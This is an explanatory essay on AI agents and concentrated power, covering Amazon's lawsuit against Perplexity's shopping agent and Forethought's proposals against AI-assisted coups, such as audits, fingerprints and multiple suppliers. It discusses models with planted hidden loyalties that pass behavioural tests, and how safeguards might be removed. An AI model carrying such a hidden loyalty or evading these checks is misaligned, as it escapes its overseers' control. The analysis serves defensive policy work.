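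Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site (PPC Land, *Court blocks Perplexity’s Comet browser from Amazon’s accounts*, 2026). In her view, the customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's.

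A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision turned on how the agent works:

1. The customer asks the agent to buy something.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the page.
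4. The customer's computer carries them out on Amazon's site.

Because Perplexity never contacts Amazon's servers directly, the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon, using the agent as a tool. It therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes their view that a ban would "impair consumer choice".

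In its latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left that decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach, relying on contract law instead of hacking law. It began blocking Meta's new agent, Muse, on 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

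Amazon has a reasonable case for wanting to be asked before agents use its site. Its spokeswoman compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords. But Amazon's terms let it refuse any agent at its "sole discretion", even one that follows all its rules. FitzGerald also points out that Amazon has its own agent that shops for customers on other companies' websites.

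FitzGerald expected Amazon to favour its business partners, which include OpenAI. So far, Amazon seems to be blocking nearly every outside company's agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that it plans to block OpenAI's and Google's too. That is fairer to Perplexity, but it doesn't help customers who want to use an agent.

The appeals court did not create a right to bring an agent. It left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service, and the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now take action against the users themselves. A shop that can close a customer's account for using an agent keeps much of its power. The ruling may also not protect an agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts Amazon directly. It best protects agents that work through the user's own computer, which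 suits the agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues propose.

FitzGerald proposes making large platforms admit all agents on equal terms, as governments once made telephone companies connect their competitors' calls. He would apply the same rules to the agents' providers, because a company that wins access for its agent today may control access for others in five years.

### Making a coup harder

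A company's terms of service would do little to restrain a general who commands an army of obedient robots. Forethought therefore proposes safeguards to restore the chance that someone refuses, notices or objects.

One proposal starts with rules on what AI may do. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Systems that help develop other AI would refuse to plant hidden loyalties in it or bypass a company's security. Government AI would not serve a political party's interests. Orders to military AI would pass through several officials or need several approvals, so that no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup.

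Requiring AI to obey the law is an incomplete safeguard, because the law itself is sometimes in dispute. After a contested election, two candidates might both claim to be the lawful president, and the AI would have to decide whose orders to follow. A leader who controls parliament can also change the law before giving the AI orders. Forethought adds that some steps that would help someone stage a coup, such as planting a hidden loyalty in an AI, may not be illegal and need their own ban.

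Developers can put such rules in a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This rule addresses the case of an executive who orders his own company's AI to help him do so. But Anthropic also trains the model and can rewrite the document, so the rule needs support from people whom the executive doesn't control.

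Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Forethought recommends that several independent groups test models in a wide range of situations to find cases in which the models would help with a coup. One conversation may reveal very little, because planning a coup can look like lobbying, and finding a weakness in a computer network is also the first step in repairing it. Developers would therefore have to keep records and look for patterns across many conversations. This would give developers more power, because they would have even more information about their users.

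### Checking for hidden loyalties

Someone can train a model to pass every behavioural test even if it has a hidden loyalty, so Forethought wants auditors to examine the model's inner workings, its training data, the code that trained it and the history of changes to that code. It also wants different teams to control different stages of development, and more than one person to review each change. These precautions must work even against the company's most senior people, who are the most likely to have the access and motive to create a hidden loyalty.

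An easier safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all of a model's parameters. If anyone alters the model, the code changes. An army could store copies of the fingerprint in several places and regularly check the model against them. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that someone had planted before the fingerprint was taken.

Researchers are still developing ways to detect hidden loyalties, so an audit might miss them. Companies may also refuse to give outsiders full access. As a fallback, Forethought suggests giving full access to an internal team and less to outsiders. This is better than nothing, but it relies on employees to investigate their own bosses.

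Armed forces could use several suppliers to reduce the risk that most of their robots are compromised, but this raises the risk that some are. If each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of having built in a secret loyalty, a robot army with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being entirely compromised. With four independent suppliers, each providing a quarter of the robots, the chance that at least three quarters are compromised falls to about one in 2,000. But the chance that at least one quarter is compromised rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, and a quarter of the army might be enough for a coup if the rest stood aside. The suppliers would also have to be independent, which they would not be if they had all used the same model to write their software.

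### Contracts, shared access and whistleblowers

Forethought considers contracts between governments and AI companies especially promising, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested that idea within a year. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's two limits on the use of Claude, but it could label the company a supply chain risk and turn to other suppliers. The Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, so a model that simply obeyed the law would have allowed them. Limits on military use and surveillance would be much harder to escape if Congress wrote them into law, because they would then bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

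Another proposal is to share powerful AI so that no small group has it alone. Forethought would give more or fewer people access depending on the danger. Most people could use AI that gives strategic advice, and if that proved too risky, every political party would still get it. AI with hacking abilities would go first to people who protect important computer systems. Several government bodies would supervise military AI, but few people would use it. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview followed roughly this pattern for hacking, except that Anthropic chose the recipients and the White House later tried to limit their number. Sharing limits power only if neither the company nor the government can cut off critics' access.

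Some plots are discovered because an employee reports them. Forethought wants secure ways to report wrongdoing and protection from retaliation. The EU already provides some of this through its Code of Practice for AI and its whistleblower directive. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) extended the directive to cover people who report breaches of the Act. But legal protection doesn't help if AI has replaced the employees who might have reported a plot.

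For that reason, Forethought would also have AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. False alarms would be a serious problem. If people made 100 million requests a day and the AI raised one false alarm per million, investigators would receive 100 false reports every day. Such alerts make more sense inside armies and AI companies, where there are fewer users and the stakes are higher.

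Someone determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but thinks that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that removing safeguards would alert others. This is plausible, but the safeguards must be in place before anyone wants to remove them.

### Matching measures to power

| Measure | Power it limits | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
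|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Buying rivals | In force | Misses small stakes and companies that grew without buying rivals |
| Abuse-of-dominance law | Shutting rivals out | In force | Slow, even in urgent cases |
| Digital Markets Act | Favouring one's own services | In force in the EU | Generative AI is not a listed service |
| Data portability and interoperability | Keeping users locked in | In force for EU gatekeepers | Users can't easily move what an agent has inferred about them |
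| Neutrality rules | Cutting off businesses that compete | Proposed | Hard to separate safety reasons from excuses |
| Public computing power | Control of hardware | In use on a small scale | Far too small to train a leading model |
| Duty of loyalty | Agents that serve their provider | Proposed for AI agents | Users rarely notice a breach |
| Disclosure of whom an agent serves | Hidden commissions | Proposed for AI agents | Doesn't reveal the better offer |
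| Right to bring one's own agent | Platforms that block agents | Proposed; US courts have settled only part of the question | Shops can still use their terms of service |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Replacing people who might refuse | Some company rules exist; untested in a real coup | Rulers and companies can change the rules |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Secret control of a model | Proposed | Detection methods are immature |
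| Several suppliers and approvals for military AI | One person commanding an army | Proposed | One disloyal supplier might be enough |
| Contract limits on military use and surveillance | Repression by the state | Tried by Anthropic; in dispute in court | The state can punish the supplier or replace it |
| Shared access to powerful AI | Exclusive capabilities | In use at companies' discretion | The owner can withdraw it |
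| Whistleblower protection | Secrecy | Partly in force in the EU | Fewer employees may be left to speak |
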